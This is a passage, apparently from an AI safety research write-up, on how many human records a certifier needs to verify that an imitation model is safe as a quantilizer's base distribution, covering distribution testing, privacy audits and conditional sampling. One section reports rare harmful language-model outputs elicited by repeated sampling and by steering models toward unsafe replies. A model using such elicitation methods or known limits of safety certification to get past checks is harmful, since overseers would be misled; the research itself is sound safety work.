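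None of these tests works if the number of possible replies is unlimited and nothing else is known about the two distributions. Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, treat tolerant testing in TV as one case of testing how well an ideal observer could tell two distributions apart at every rate of false alarms. If both distributions can be anything on the real line, the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least 1 in the worst case, however many samples it uses, so no test can guarantee better results than tossing a coin.

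If repeat audits only need to agree with each other, even when the human is neither equal to M nor ε-far from it, a replicable tester needs fewer samples than a tolerant one. *Replicable Uniformity Testing* (2024) describes a replicable tester for uniform M that uses far fewer than n samples, while building one from a tolerant tester would take nearly n. But the replicable tester could reject an imitator at a TV distance of 0.01 every time.

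### Tolerance when most replies are stock phrases

As with ordinary testing, the cost depends on M's shape as well as on n. Canonne and colleagues also worked it out for each known M, up to logarithmic factors. We first delete M's rarest replies, up to a total probability of order ε₂. If N replies are left, tolerance adds

N·ρ + (Σ √M(a))²·ρ²

to the cost of an ordinary test, where the sum runs over the N remaining replies. The squared sum also measures how hard a distribution is to learn. When all replies are equally likely, both N and the squared sum are close to n, which gives back the general formula.

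With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, ρ = 1. If M puts 95% of its probability on 1,000 stock replies, N is about 1,000, and tolerance adds about 2,000 records to the roughly 10⁴ that the certifier needs anyway. If M instead spreads half of its probability evenly over the other replies, N is close to 10¹⁸ and the saving almost disappears.

In the first case, the certifier's million records are enough for a tolerant test. If the certifier again groups the rare replies as "other", the observed frequencies have an expected TV error of at most 0.016. If the human is within 0.01 of M, the measured distance should be at most about 0.026. If the human is more than 0.1 away, grouping the rare replies can reduce that distance by at most 0.05, so the measured distance should be at least about 0.034. A cutoff of 0.03 separates these two possibilities.

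The certifier doesn't need to know in advance that the human's replies are concentrated. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a learner that needs a number of samples proportional to the size of the smallest set that holds nearly all the probability, and that determines this size as it draws samples.

### Kinds of closeness that cost little to accept

A certifier could also ask for tolerance in something other than TV. Daskalakis and colleagues compared several measures, always rejecting when TV is at least ε, and found that the cost depends heavily on which one defines "close". One of them is the chi-squared divergence of the human from the imitator:

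χ²(H‖M) = Σ (H(a) − M(a))²/M(a)

One measure of how close the imitator is to the human is the KL divergence of the human's distribution from the imitator's, which ordinary training reduces. Another is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the probabilities the two distributions give each outcome.

| What the test must accept | M known | M only sampled |
|---|---|---|
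| H = M | √n/ε² | larger of √n/ε² and n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) |
| ℓ2 distance up to about ε/√n | no extra cost | no extra cost |
| χ²(H‖M) up to ε²/4 | no extra cost | n/log n |
| KL(H‖M) up to ε²/4 | n/log n | n/log n |
| TV up to ε/2 | n/log n | n/log n |

The entries with n/log n are for a fixed ε. All the tests reject based on TV, because no finite number of samples is enough to reject based on KL.

When M is known, allowing for chi-squared closeness requires no extra records because a test can measure it directly. With m records, a version of Pearson's statistic has an average of m·χ²(H‖M). If the human is close, χ² is at most ε²/4, and if TV is at least ε, χ² is at least 4ε². At ε = 0.1, the test therefore has to distinguish 0.0025 from 0.04. Random variation in the statistic is about √n, so √n/ε² records are enough to distinguish the two cases.

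Tolerating a small KL divergence takes far more samples than tolerating a small chi-squared divergence, even though the two nearly agree when H and M are almost proportional everywhere. They differ enormously when the human has favourites, meaning replies the human gives far more often than M does. Suppose M is uniform over the 2⁶⁰ replies, and the human matches it except for one reply with probability 10⁻⁵. TV is 10⁻⁵ and KL is about 0.0003, but χ² is about 115 million. To keep χ² below 0.0025, the favourite's probability can be at most about 5×10⁻¹¹. Chi-squared tolerance takes fewer samples because it excludes the favourites that make a close human look like a distant one, as does the ℓ2 condition.

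When M can only be sampled, even chi-squared tolerance takes about n/log n samples. Daskalakis and colleagues prove this by taking two distributions that are hard to compare and blending each with the other in proportions of two to one. The certifier can simulate samples from the blends by mixing the original samples, so the blends must also be hard to compare. Neither blend gives any reply more than twice the probability that the other does, so their chi-squared divergence is small whenever the originals are close enough. Tolerant closeness testing would therefore be just as hard even if M were guaranteed to satisfy a ratio bound with r = 2.

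### Chi-squared closeness penalizes the wrong error

The chi-squared divergence divides by M(a), so it is large when the human often gives replies that the imitator rarely gives. A quantilizer becomes dangerous in the opposite case, when the imitator often gives replies that the human rarely gives. For each reply that M gives more often than H, the term (H(a) − M(a))²/M(a) is at most M(a) − H(a), however large the ratio M(a)/H(a), so all such replies together add at most TV to the divergence.

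In the disaster example, χ²(H‖M) is about 0.001 if the imitator takes its extra 10⁻³ of probability evenly from all other actions. A chi-squared tolerant test with ε = 0.1 must accept any imitator for which this divergence is at most 0.0025, including this one, even though it is dangerous for a 0.01-quantilizer.

The test can also reject an imitator that is almost harmless. Suppose the human says "maybe" 1% of the time and the imitator never does, but the imitator keeps all other replies in the same proportions. The TV distance is 0.01, and every other reply is about 1.01 times as likely as for the human, so the quantilizer's guarantee is about 1% weaker. But χ²(H‖M) is infinite, so the test isn't guaranteed to accept this imitator.

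Reversing the divergence would penalize the imitator for doing something much more often than the human does. In the disaster example, χ²(M‖H) divides by the human's 10⁻⁹ instead of the imitator's 10⁻³, so it is about 1,000. But the sample-efficient test has to divide by probabilities that the certifier knows, and the certifier knows only M's.

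## Why samples alone cannot certify a bound on probability ratios

A certifier with a million records of human behaviour would catch the imitator in the disaster example. That imitator takes the disastrous action once in a thousand draws, so a human who matched it would have left about a thousand records of the action, and the real human has almost certainly left none. But if the imitator takes an action so rarely that the records would probably not contain it even if the human took it just as often, the certifier can't tell from its absence whether the human takes it less often. The ratio bound that a quantilizer relies on, M(a) ≤ r·H(a), has to hold for those actions too.

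### Two humans and one rare action

Pick any number of records m, and let M give some action a probability p far below 1/m. Now imagine two humans. The matching human behaves exactly like M. The abstaining human never takes the rare action and does something common and harmless in its place, but otherwise behaves like M. With a million records and p = 10⁻⁹, they compare as follows:

| | Matching human | Abstaining human |
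|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rare action | 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| TV from M | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Smallest valid r | 1 | none |
| Chance that the records contain the action | 0.1% | 0 |

We can produce the abstaining human's records by replacing each rare action in the matching human's records with the harmless one. The two sets of records differ only if the rare action occurs, which has probability at most mp. Under any rule, the chance of accepting therefore differs between the two humans by at most mp, or 0.001 here. A certifier who accepts the matching human two-thirds of the time must accept the abstaining human at least 66.5% of the time, but a valid test would accept the abstaining human at most a third of the time.

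Collecting more records doesn't solve the problem, because for every m there is a p small enough to make the argument work. Nor does reading M's probabilities, because M is the same in both cases. Those probabilities only show how rare the action is, and so how many records this particular M would require. The records are just as uninformative if the human takes the action with probability p/1,000 rather than never, in which case the smallest valid r is about 1,000.

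Sampling from both sides and deciding along the way when to stop does not solve the problem. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) considers procedures that estimate the logarithm of the largest ratio, counting only outcomes that both distributions can produce. It shows that, for any accuracy and any level of confidence, every procedure that eventually stops fails on some pair of distributions, even with only two outcomes. The reason is that a procedure run on a human and an imitator who both always reply "yes" must stop at some point, so there is a number N such that it almost always stops within N samples. If both also reply "no", but with probabilities far below 1/N, the procedure will almost always stop with the same answer, whatever the ratio between those two probabilities.

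An infinite ratio on one rare action may still do little harm. If no action does more harm than C, a 0.01-quantilizer takes the action in the table with probability at most 10⁻⁷, so the expected harm from it is at most 10⁻⁷·C. If the human's average harm is again 10⁻⁹·C, this is no more than the bound guaranteed with H as the base. The more records the certifier has, the less expected harm a single hidden action can add. The larger danger is many rare actions hidden together. The person who uses only half of the 2⁶⁰ replies never gives the replies that make up the other half of M's output, and a million records don't reveal this. If there is no limit on the harm an action can do, one rare action is enough to void the guarantee.

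### Divergences that contain ratios

KL and chi-squared divergence fail in the same way, as Daskalakis and colleagues prove. Suppose M always replies "yes", and the human either does the same or replies "no" with some tiny probability p. If the human always replies "yes", KL(H‖M) and χ²(H‖M) are zero. If the human sometimes replies "no", both are infinite. Telling these cases apart takes on the order of 1/p records, and p can be as small as we like. So no finite number of records is enough for a test that must reject whenever one of these divergences is large.

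In this example the human does something that the imitator never does, which doesn't endanger a quantilizer. Exchanging their roles returns us to the abstaining human, for whom KL(M‖H) and χ²(M‖H) are infinite. Knowing M helps more after the exchange, because p is then one of M's own probabilities, and a certifier can work out how many records would be enough for that M. In the original example, no sample size is enough even for a certifier who knows that M always says "yes".

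The number of records needed also depends on the direction of the divergence. Daskalakis and colleagues note that if M is uniform, testing KL(H‖M) takes only about √n records, because M leaves out no reply that the human could give. In the running example, that is about a billion records. Testing KL(M‖H) takes about n ln n, or 5×10¹⁹, for reasons explained below.

Estimating KL(M‖H) is also impossible without further assumptions. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) shows that the worst-case error is infinite for any number of samples. In a version of their example, M says "yes" half the time, one human says it once in 20 million replies, and another says it with probability e^(−10,000,000). A million records of either human will probably contain no "yes", but the divergence is about 8 nats for the first human and 5 million for the second. A test would easily distinguish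 M from either human, so this example shows only that the divergence can't be measured, not that a large divergence can't be detected.

Estimation becomes possible if the largest ratio M(a)/H(a) is at most some known f. Bu and colleagues found that it then takes on the order of n·f/log n human records, and Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) independently found the same in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*. With f = 1.5, the running example would take about 4×10¹⁶ records. But a certifier who could justify assuming such an f would already have a bound on the ratio.

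### The same question in data privacy

A program that answers questions about a database is differentially private if changing one person's entry alters the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Google, Apple and other companies have deployed such programs, usually without releasing the software. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) ask how many times an outsider would have to run a program to verify that it is private.

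Running the program on two databases that differ in one entry gives samples from two distributions, and the outsider has to check that their probabilities never differ by more than a factor of r. The certifier has the same problem, with M and H as the two distributions. Privacy limits the ratio in both directions, while a quantilizer needs a limit in only one, but the hard cases in the paper also violate the bound in that direction.

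Gilbert and McMillan prove that an outsider with only samples cannot verify the bound if the test must accept whenever the bound holds, even when H and M differ. For r = 1.5, their hard case could have M take an action with probability 10⁻⁹ while the human takes it with probability either 1.5×10⁻⁹ or about 2×10⁻¹⁸. The ratio M(a)/H(a) is 0.67 for the first human and over 400 million for the second. Both humans have a nonzero probability of taking each action that M takes, so the impossibility doesn't depend on a probability of exactly zero.

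They also prove that verifying a ratio bound is at least as hard as telling apart two distributions that violate it. Suppose a tester could verify the bound with m samples from each side. Take any M and H that violate it, and a batch of m replies from one of them. We can draw m fresh replies from M and give the tester both batches. The tester should accept if the unknown batch also came from M, because it is then comparing M with itself, and reject if the batch came from H. Its answer would therefore identify the source of the batch. But the abstaining human violates the bound, and when p is small enough, no procedure can tell that human from M with m samples. This creates a conflict for privacy, because a strong guarantee is meant to make the two distributions hard to tell apart.

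### What a description of the probabilities adds

Verification becomes possible if the program's owner provides a full description of both distributions, even if the outsider doesn't trust it. The tester must then accept if the bound holds and the description is exactly right, but it may reject a perfectly private program because of a small error in the description.

The cost depends on β, the smallest probability of any outcome, and on the accuracy α. For the ratio bound, the tester must reject if the true ratio exceeds r·e^α, so α = 0.1 allows an excess of about 10%. The lower bound is on the order of

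1/(βα²)

Suppose M gives a reply probability 1.5β, and the description gives the human's probability as β when it is really 0.9β. In m records, the expected number of occurrences is mβ if the description is right and 0.9mβ if the true probability is 0.9β. These differ by 0.1mβ, while the count varies by about √(mβ), so the difference exceeds the variation once m is above 100/β, which is 1/(βα²) with α = 0.1.

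A company can describe both distributions when its own program produces them. For an imitator, M's probabilities give only half of the description, because nobody can write down the human distribution H. The certifier's best substitute for the other half is the claim that H equals M, and the tester is then required to accept M only if it is an exact copy of H.

β is the smallest of n probabilities that add up to one, so it is at most 1/n. In the running example it equals 1/n, so with α = 0.1 the lower bound is about 10²⁰ human replies. Certifying a real language model would take far more, because it gives even absurd strings of words some positive probability, which makes β much smaller. Most of the human replies would be used to check replies that M practically never gives.

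The approximate ratio bound, M(S) ≤ r·H(S) + δ, ignores violations that have a small total probability. Gilbert and McMillan's lower bound for testing it with samples alone is nearly n samples, and at least 1/α², where α is the amount by which the true δ may exceed the permitted one. The number is so close to n because, for r = 1, the problem is tolerant closeness testing in total variation distance. Their test takes about n/α² samples for moderate r.

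If the tester is also given a description of each distribution, about √n/α² samples are enough. The tester checks that the described distributions satisfy the bound, then runs an identity test on the samples to check that they match the descriptions. If each true distribution is within TV α of its description, the bound holds for the true distributions with δ increased by at most (1 + r)·α. When the imitator's distribution M is known, only the human distribution H needs testing.

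| To verify, with α = 0.1 | When the tester must accept | Human replies in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound, samples only | Whenever the bound holds | No number is enough |
| Ratio bound, with description | Only if the description is exact | At least 10²⁰ |
| Approximate bound, samples only | Whenever the bound holds | Nearly 10¹⁸ or more |
| Approximate bound, with description | Only if the description is exact | 10¹¹ is enough |

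The lower bounds in the second and third rows hold for r below 2. Gilbert and McMillan also show that a partial description of the distributions can be no help. Even if we know the average output under both distributions, we still can't verify the ratio bound, because a rare outcome barely affects an average.

The last row looks feasible only because α is 0.1. The 0.01-quantilizer needs a δ of about 10⁻⁹, and with an α of that size √n/α² is 10²⁷, the same as for TV. Allowing r = 1.5 greatly reduces the number of records needed, at least when M is uniform. If the approximate bound (1.5, δ) fails, more than δn replies are less than two-thirds as likely to come from the human as from M. Each adds at least 1/(9n²) to the sum of squared differences between H and M, so the expected number of matching pairs rises by a factor of at least 1 + δ/9. With δ = 10⁻⁹, this is an excess of about 10⁻¹⁰, whereas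 a human at a TV of 10⁻⁹ may produce an excess of only 4×10⁻¹⁸. Counting matches therefore takes on the order of √n/δ records, or about 4×10¹⁹ with the same constants as before. The quantilizer's expected cost would then be at most 2.5×10⁻⁷·C.

Another approach is to learn an imitator from the records with a guaranteed approximate ratio bound. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Hockey-stick Divergence* (Ueno and Wolfer, 2026) studies this, but with the human and the model swapped: H(S) ≤ r·M(S) + δ. With r = 1.5, its method keeps the average δ to at most e^(−m/(12n)), so guaranteeing 10⁻⁹ in the running example takes about 3×10²⁰ records. With a million records, no method can guarantee an average δ below about 0.22.

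This method would be a poor way to build a quantilizer's base distribution. It adds a constant to the count of every possible reply, so that no reply gets too little probability in the model. At r = 1.5, a fifth of the model's probability is spread evenly over all 2⁶⁰ replies, including any the human would never give.

Auditors of privacy software mostly look for violations. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) reports that earlier methods needed millions of samples to approximate the ratio for one faulty program, and offers tests that detect violations with far fewer. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) replaces the approximate ratio bound with a smoother measure of difference, because powerful tests of the bound itself are hard to build with a reasonable number of samples. Finding a violation is good evidence against the program, but an auditor who finds none may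 have missed a rare output.

### Seeing every reply at least once

When M is uniform and known, the simplest way to rule out an abstaining human is to wait until every reply has turned up. If j replies are still missing and H equals M, the next record is one of them with probability j/n, so finding one takes n/j records on average. Adding this up for every j from n down to 1 gives

n·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ n ln n

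This is the coupon-collector problem. Half of the replies turn up within about 0.7n records, but the last one takes another n on average. Seeing all of them takes about n ln n records, which in the running example is 2⁶⁰ × 41.6, or about 5×10¹⁹. The human would need about 1.5 trillion years to produce that many at one reply per second.

A cleverer test can't save much. Suppose the human avoids one reply, chosen at random, and uses the others equally often. The chi-squared calculation from Paninski's hard case applies here too. If L is the probability of the records averaged over the choice of missing reply, divided by their probability under M, the average of (L − 1)² is at most about

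e^(m/n)/n

This stays close to zero until m is nearly n ln n. A valid tester needs at least 4.7×10¹⁹ records, even though the total variation distance between the human and M is only 1/n.

Seeing a reply once shows that the human sometimes gives it, but not how often. To bound every ratio to within about 10%, the certifier has to see each reply many times. Gilbert and McMillan's test for this takes on the order of ln n/(β²α²) samples. A standard Chernoff bound on the counts reduces that number to ln n/(βα²), which is 5×10²¹ in the running example.

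With a million records, the certifier could see all 1,024 single words, which takes about 7,000 records, and measure each word's frequency to within about 10%, which takes on the order of 700,000. Seeing every two-word reply takes about 15 million records, compared with 100,000 for an ordinary identity test.

### One event named in advance

If the certifier cares about only one event, such as "the reply recommends a particular drug", and names it before looking at the records, the number of possible replies does not affect how many records are needed. If the event's probability were above 3/m, the chance that none of m records contained it would be below e⁻³, or about 5%. A million records without the event therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the human's probability of producing it is at most 3×10⁻⁶. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ takes three billion records without the event.

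The number of samples needed is on the order of 1/p because an event with probability p occurs about once in 1/p draws. With far fewer records, the certifier will probably not see the event at all, whether its probability is p, p/2 or zero. Daskalakis and colleagues contrast this with common events, where telling a probability of 1/2 from 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, while telling ε from 2ε takes only on the order of 1/ε. The count of a rare event in m samples has a standard deviation of only about √(mp), so a doubling of its probability is detectable after a few occurrences.

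To establish a ratio bound, the certifier needs evidence that the human causes the event often enough. An upper limit on the human's probability isn't sufficient. Suppose M causes an event with probability 10⁻⁹, and the certifier wants to accept if the human's probability is the same and reject if it is less than two-thirds of that. With seven billion records, the expected count is 7 in the first case and below 4.7 in the second. If the certifier accepts when the event occurs at least six times, it will be right over two-thirds of the time in either case. With a million records, the certifier can apply the same rule to an event that M causes with probability seven in a million.

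Checking K events that each have probability p takes about (ln K)/p records, which is only a logarithmic factor more than checking one. In the running example, checking all n replies means K = n and p = 1/n, which gives n ln n again.

The certifier has to name the event before seeing the samples, because they can always find a suspicious one afterwards. In the running example, almost any fresh reply from M will be missing from the human's million records, even if M matches the human perfectly.

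Grouping replies into one event can expose a discrepancy that checking each reply separately would miss. Suppose the imitator puts 10⁻³ of its probability on instructions for causing the same disaster, spread evenly over a trillion wordings. Each wording has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so checking them individually would take at least 10¹⁵ records, while checking them as a single event would take about 7,000. But the certifier must know what to look for and be able to recognise it in any wording.

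### Measuring harm in the imitator alone

A certifier who can recognise harmful replies doesn't need the human records. If M gives a harmful reply with probability h, a 0.01-quantilizer does so with probability at most 100h. To show that this probability is at most 10⁻⁷, the certifier needs to show that h is at most 10⁻⁹. The certifier can do this with 95% confidence by sampling three billion replies from M and finding none harmful, which takes computing time instead of a person's time.

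Checking only a few replies can miss harmful ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five language models 313 harmful requests and had an automated judge score the replies. Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but to 74% at least once when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that events too unlikely to show up in testing will still occur once enough people use a model.

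Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, then sample from this unsafe version. Each harmful reply is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives some harmful reply 100 times as often, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of giving a harmful reply, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain an average of 0.05 harmful replies. The method works well only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm as the original.

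For probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits the rare event into stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a billion. Developers can also extrapolate from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how the highest probabilities of bad behaviour grow with the number of queries, and use this to predict risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they test.

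All these methods need someone to specify the harm, and quantilizers are meant for situations where nobody can. MIRI gives the example of an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market and whose utility function leaves out whether it causes a crash. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* likewise treats the cost function as unknown. If the designers had a judge that recognised every cost, they could subtract those costs from the utility function and would have much less reason to quantilize.

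A judge can still check for harms that the designers thought of. But even with billions of replies from M, the certifier has no way to identify the ones that cause harms the designers did not think of.

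## What stronger access to the human or the imitator would change

So far the certifier has only collected human replies. Researchers have also studied testers that can look up how likely an outcome is, or restrict which outcomes may occur, and these often need thousands of samples instead of billions. Nearly all of this reduction requires stronger access to the human. With stronger access to the imitator alone, the certifier still needs at least about √n/ε² human replies, or 10¹¹ in the running example, because that many are needed even when M is fully known.

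### Asking for probabilities

Some models let a tester name any outcome and learn its exact probability, as Gay, He and colleagues (2025) mention in *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy*. Suppose the certifier could do this for the human as well as the imitator. TV is then an average that the certifier can estimate using only the imitator's replies:

TV(H, M) = average of max(0, 1 − H(a)/M(a)), with a drawn from M

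If TV is above 0.1, more than a tenth of M's output consists of replies that M gives more often than the human does. Eleven replies from M are again enough, because the certifier can spot such a reply by comparing its probability under M with its probability under the human. Telling a TV of 0.05 from 0.1 would take about 1,400 replies from M, compared with at least 7×10¹⁷ passive human records.

Probability queries would also restore a useful guarantee for the quantilizer. The certifier could draw three billion replies from M and check whether M(a) exceeds 1.5·H(a) for any of them. If it never does, the certifier can be 95% confident that replies violating this limit make up at most 10⁻⁹ of M's output, and therefore that the approximate ratio bound holds with r = 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁹. The certifier still could not confirm the exact ratio bound, because a single violation could be on any of the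 2⁶⁰ replies.

A certifier can make these queries if the reference is itself a language model, but a person can't answer them. People may know that they agree to a certain request about 70% of the time, but they can't tell by introspection whether they would give a particular six-word reply once in 10¹⁵ occasions or once in 10¹⁸. The quantilizer tolerates some error, since the same check would still establish r = 3 if every reported probability were right to within a factor of two. But if a person estimates the probability of a disastrous action at one in a million when it is really one in a billion, the true r could be 1,000 times larger than the certifier thinks.

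### Comparing two replies directly

A conditional sample is a draw from H restricted to a set S that the tester chooses, so each reply a in S has probability H(a)/H(S). *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2012) studies this kind of access, which another group proposed independently at about the same time. In the simplest version, the tester can draw from H itself or from H restricted to any two outcomes.

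Paninski's hard case shows how much this helps. M is uniform, and the human gives half of the replies 20% more often than M does and the other half 20% less often. The certifier can proceed as follows:

1. Draw one ordinary human reply, a. It is one of the human's more common replies with probability 0.6.
2. Draw one reply, b, from M. It is one of the human's less common replies with probability 0.5.
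3. Draw 200 conditional samples from the human, restricted to a and b. If H equals M, a comes up half the time. If a is a more common reply and b a less common one, a comes up 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 60% of the time.
4. Do this for five pairs, and reject if a comes up more than 115 times for any of them.

The certifier accepts about 93% of the time when H equals M and rejects about 73% of the time when the human is tilted. This takes 1,000 conditional samples, compared with about 10¹¹ ordinary ones. A passive certifier could also compare a with b, but it would need about 10²⁰ records to get 200 that were either a or b.

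These thresholds suit the tilted human. For a uniform M, Canonne, Ron and Servedio give a test that works against every human at distance ε and takes about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, for any n. If TV is at least ε, a share of at least order ε of the human's replies are ones the human gives noticeably more often than M does, and a similar share of all possible replies are ones the human gives noticeably less often. A few times 1/ε draws from the human and as many from M will therefore produce a revealing pair, with one reply from each group.

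When M is uneven, most pairs contain one reply that is much more likely than the other. If it is K times as likely, measuring the ratio to within a relative error η takes about K/η² conditional samples, because the less likely reply rarely comes up. The number of samples needed for identity testing with pairs therefore depends slightly on n. *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (Narayanan, 2020) found that this number is about √(log n)/ε², or roughly 650 in the running example.

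### Conditioning on any set

A tester that can condition on sets of any size can avoid comparing pairs of replies with very different probabilities. Suppose M gives one reply a probability of 0.01 and each of 10,000 others a probability of 10⁻⁶. The tester can restrict the human to these 10,001 replies, and if H equals M, the first reply will come up half the time. Canonne, Ron and Servedio used such comparisons to test identity with about 1/ε⁴ samples, regardless of the number of possible replies. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2015) reduced this to about 1/ε², which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

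Choosing a matching set requires knowing M, which the tester doesn't know in closeness testing. Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2014) proved in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries* that the number of samples then has to grow with n, at least as fast as √(log log n). In their hard case, both distributions use only a small part of the outcome space, and the size of that part is random. Its outcomes form groups of rapidly increasing size, and the two distributions divide the probability differently between neighbouring groups. A tester that doesn't know how many outcomes are in use usually picks either a set so small that it contains none of them or one so large that a single sample from it reveals almost nothing.

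With passive samples, identity and closeness testing both take a power of n. With conditional samples, only closeness testing depends on n, though very weakly. Falahatgar and colleagues had found a test that takes about log log n/ε⁵ samples, and Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Kumar (2023), in *Tight Lower Bound on Equivalence Testing in Conditional Sampling Model*, raised the lower bound to nearly log log n. The best current test, from Adar, Fischer and Levi (2025), in *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model*, takes about

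log log n/ε + 1/ε⁵

In the running example, log log n is less than 4 and the other term is 100,000, so the gap matters little to a certifier.

These tests are adaptive: they choose later sets after seeing earlier answers. A certifier who wanted to print a questionnaire in advance would need a non-adaptive test. Kamath's *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (October 2026) showed that about log n/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient for non-adaptive closeness testing, again up to logarithmic factors. The previous best non-adaptive test took about log¹² n/ε², which in the running example is 3×10²¹ samples, far more than a passive test needs. The new one takes about 4,000, which is also fewer than the 100,000 for the adaptive test. The adaptive test needs fewer samples only when log n exceeds 1/ε³, which here means replies longer than about 140 words.

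Kamath's test builds each set by including every outcome with the same probability, and it tries many different probabilities. It looks for an outcome whose share of the set differs between the two distributions. The log n is unavoidable because the tester has to guess the right scale. Suppose both distributions use the same 2ʲ outcomes, with j picked at random between 1 and 60, and are tilted in opposite directions. The tester learns something from a set only if it contains at least two of the outcomes in use, and learns little if it contains many, so each set is useful for only a few values of j. Non-adaptive identity testing has the same problem, so the gap between identity and closeness testing disappears. One round of adaptivity brings identity testing back to 1/ε².

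Conditioning also lets a tolerant test use far fewer samples. Narayanan shows that estimating the distance to a known M to within ε takes about 1/ε⁴ conditional samples. For an error of 0.025, which is small enough to tell a TV of 0.05 from 0.1, that is about 2.6 million samples, compared with at least 7×10¹⁷ passive ones. When both distributions are unknown, the method of Adar and colleagues takes about 1/ε⁷ conditional samples, or 1.6×10¹¹ at the same error.

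### Rare replies under conditioning

None of these kinds of access makes it feasible to certify the total variation distance of 10⁻⁹ that the 0.01-quantilizer needs. At ε = 10⁻⁹, the lower bound of 1/ε² is 10¹⁸ conditional samples, compared with 10²⁷ passive ones.

Conditioning can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to check a single action named in advance. Suppose M gives the action a probability of 10⁻⁹ and gives other actions probabilities of 10⁻¹, 10⁻², and so on down to 10⁻⁸. The certifier can measure how often the human takes the most common of these actions, then compare each action with the next. Each of the eight comparisons involves a ratio of about ten and takes about 1,000 samples for an error of 10%. Even if all the errors are in the same direction, the certifier learns the human's probability of taking the named action to within a factor of about two. Checking the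 same action passively took seven billion records.

This works only if the intermediate actions exist. Suppose M says "yes" with probability 1 − φ and spreads the remaining φ evenly over all other replies. One human matches M, and another gives each of the other replies a thousandth as often. The two humans' answers have the same distribution if the certifier's set leaves out "yes", and both humans say "yes" with probability at least 1 − φ if the set includes it. As with passive samples, any given number of queries is very unlikely to reveal the difference if φ is small enough, so conditional samples can't certify the ratio bound either. Canonne, Ron and Servedio use the same distribution to show that estimating one reply's probability can take 1/φ queries.

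General methods avoid the problem by excluding the rarest outcomes from their guarantees. Adar and colleagues can estimate a given reply's probability with about log log n samples, plus a term that depends on the accuracy, but their guarantee excludes a set of replies with total probability c. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/c, so to be sure of covering a harmful reply whose probability is 10⁻⁹, the certifier would again need billions of samples.

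### Choosing the first words

A weaker kind of conditioning fixes some parts of an outcome and samples the rest. A language model writes from left to right, so giving it the first three words of a reply and letting it continue produces an exact conditional sample from M. *Monotonicity Testing of High-Dimensional Distributions with Subcube Conditioning* (2025) notes that sampling software often allows such queries.

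*Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2024) gives a closeness test that fixes only the beginning of each outcome. For replies written as strings of b bits, the test takes about b/ε² queries. The tester picks a position at random, draws the bits before it from one distribution, and compares how the two distributions choose the next bit after that beginning. If the next bit had the same distribution in both after every beginning, the two distributions would be equal. The proof shows that if their total variation distance is ε, the differences in the next bit, suitably measured and summed over positions, are at least ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

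In the running example b is 60, so the formula gives 6,000 queries, although the constants and logarithms in the proof raise this to more than a million. Doubling the length of the reply roughly doubles the number of queries. With passive samples, each extra word multiplied the number of samples needed for identity testing by 32.

Presenting a chosen prompt to a person is a special case of conditional sampling, and the conditioning is exact as long as the imitator will receive its prompts in the same way. The certifier can test the prompts that matter without waiting for them to arise. For any given prompt, however, the certifier still gets only passive samples of the human's replies.

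If the certifier instead fixes the first words of the reply itself, the person's continuation may not follow H's conditional distribution given those words. Suppose a person begins a reply with "Frankly, I" only when annoyed. The conditional distribution after those words then contains only annoyed replies. But if the certifier shows the words to the same person in a calm mood and asks for the rest, the answer will probably be calm. A person will also continue words that they would never have written, for which H has no conditional distribution.

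A developer could avoid this mismatch by training the imitator to copy a procedure in which a person sees the text so far and adds one word, instead of copying a person's whole replies. Queries about the next word would then be exact by definition. But the quantilizer's guarantee would depend on the average harm this procedure does, and people have much less experience with the procedure than with ordinary human replies.

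Filling in a blank may come more naturally. Gay and colleagues study a tester that can fix every part of an outcome but one and sample the remaining part. Their test can take a random recorded reply, remove a random word and ask for a replacement. If M satisfies a condition under which large differences always appear in single words, the formula gives about 10⁴ queries for a six-word reply at a TV of 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on M.

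The condition fails for mixtures. Suppose a person writes formal replies half the time and casual ones otherwise, while an imitator writes formal replies 90% of the time. The missing word in a formal reply will be formal in both cases, so predicting it correctly doesn't show that the imitator has the right proportions. Gay and colleagues extend the test to mixtures of a few well-behaved distributions by also using ordinary samples to check how often each kind occurs.

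The table compares the main kinds of access at ε = 0.1, with constants and most logarithmic factors left out.

| What the tester can ask for | M known | M unknown |
|---|---|---|
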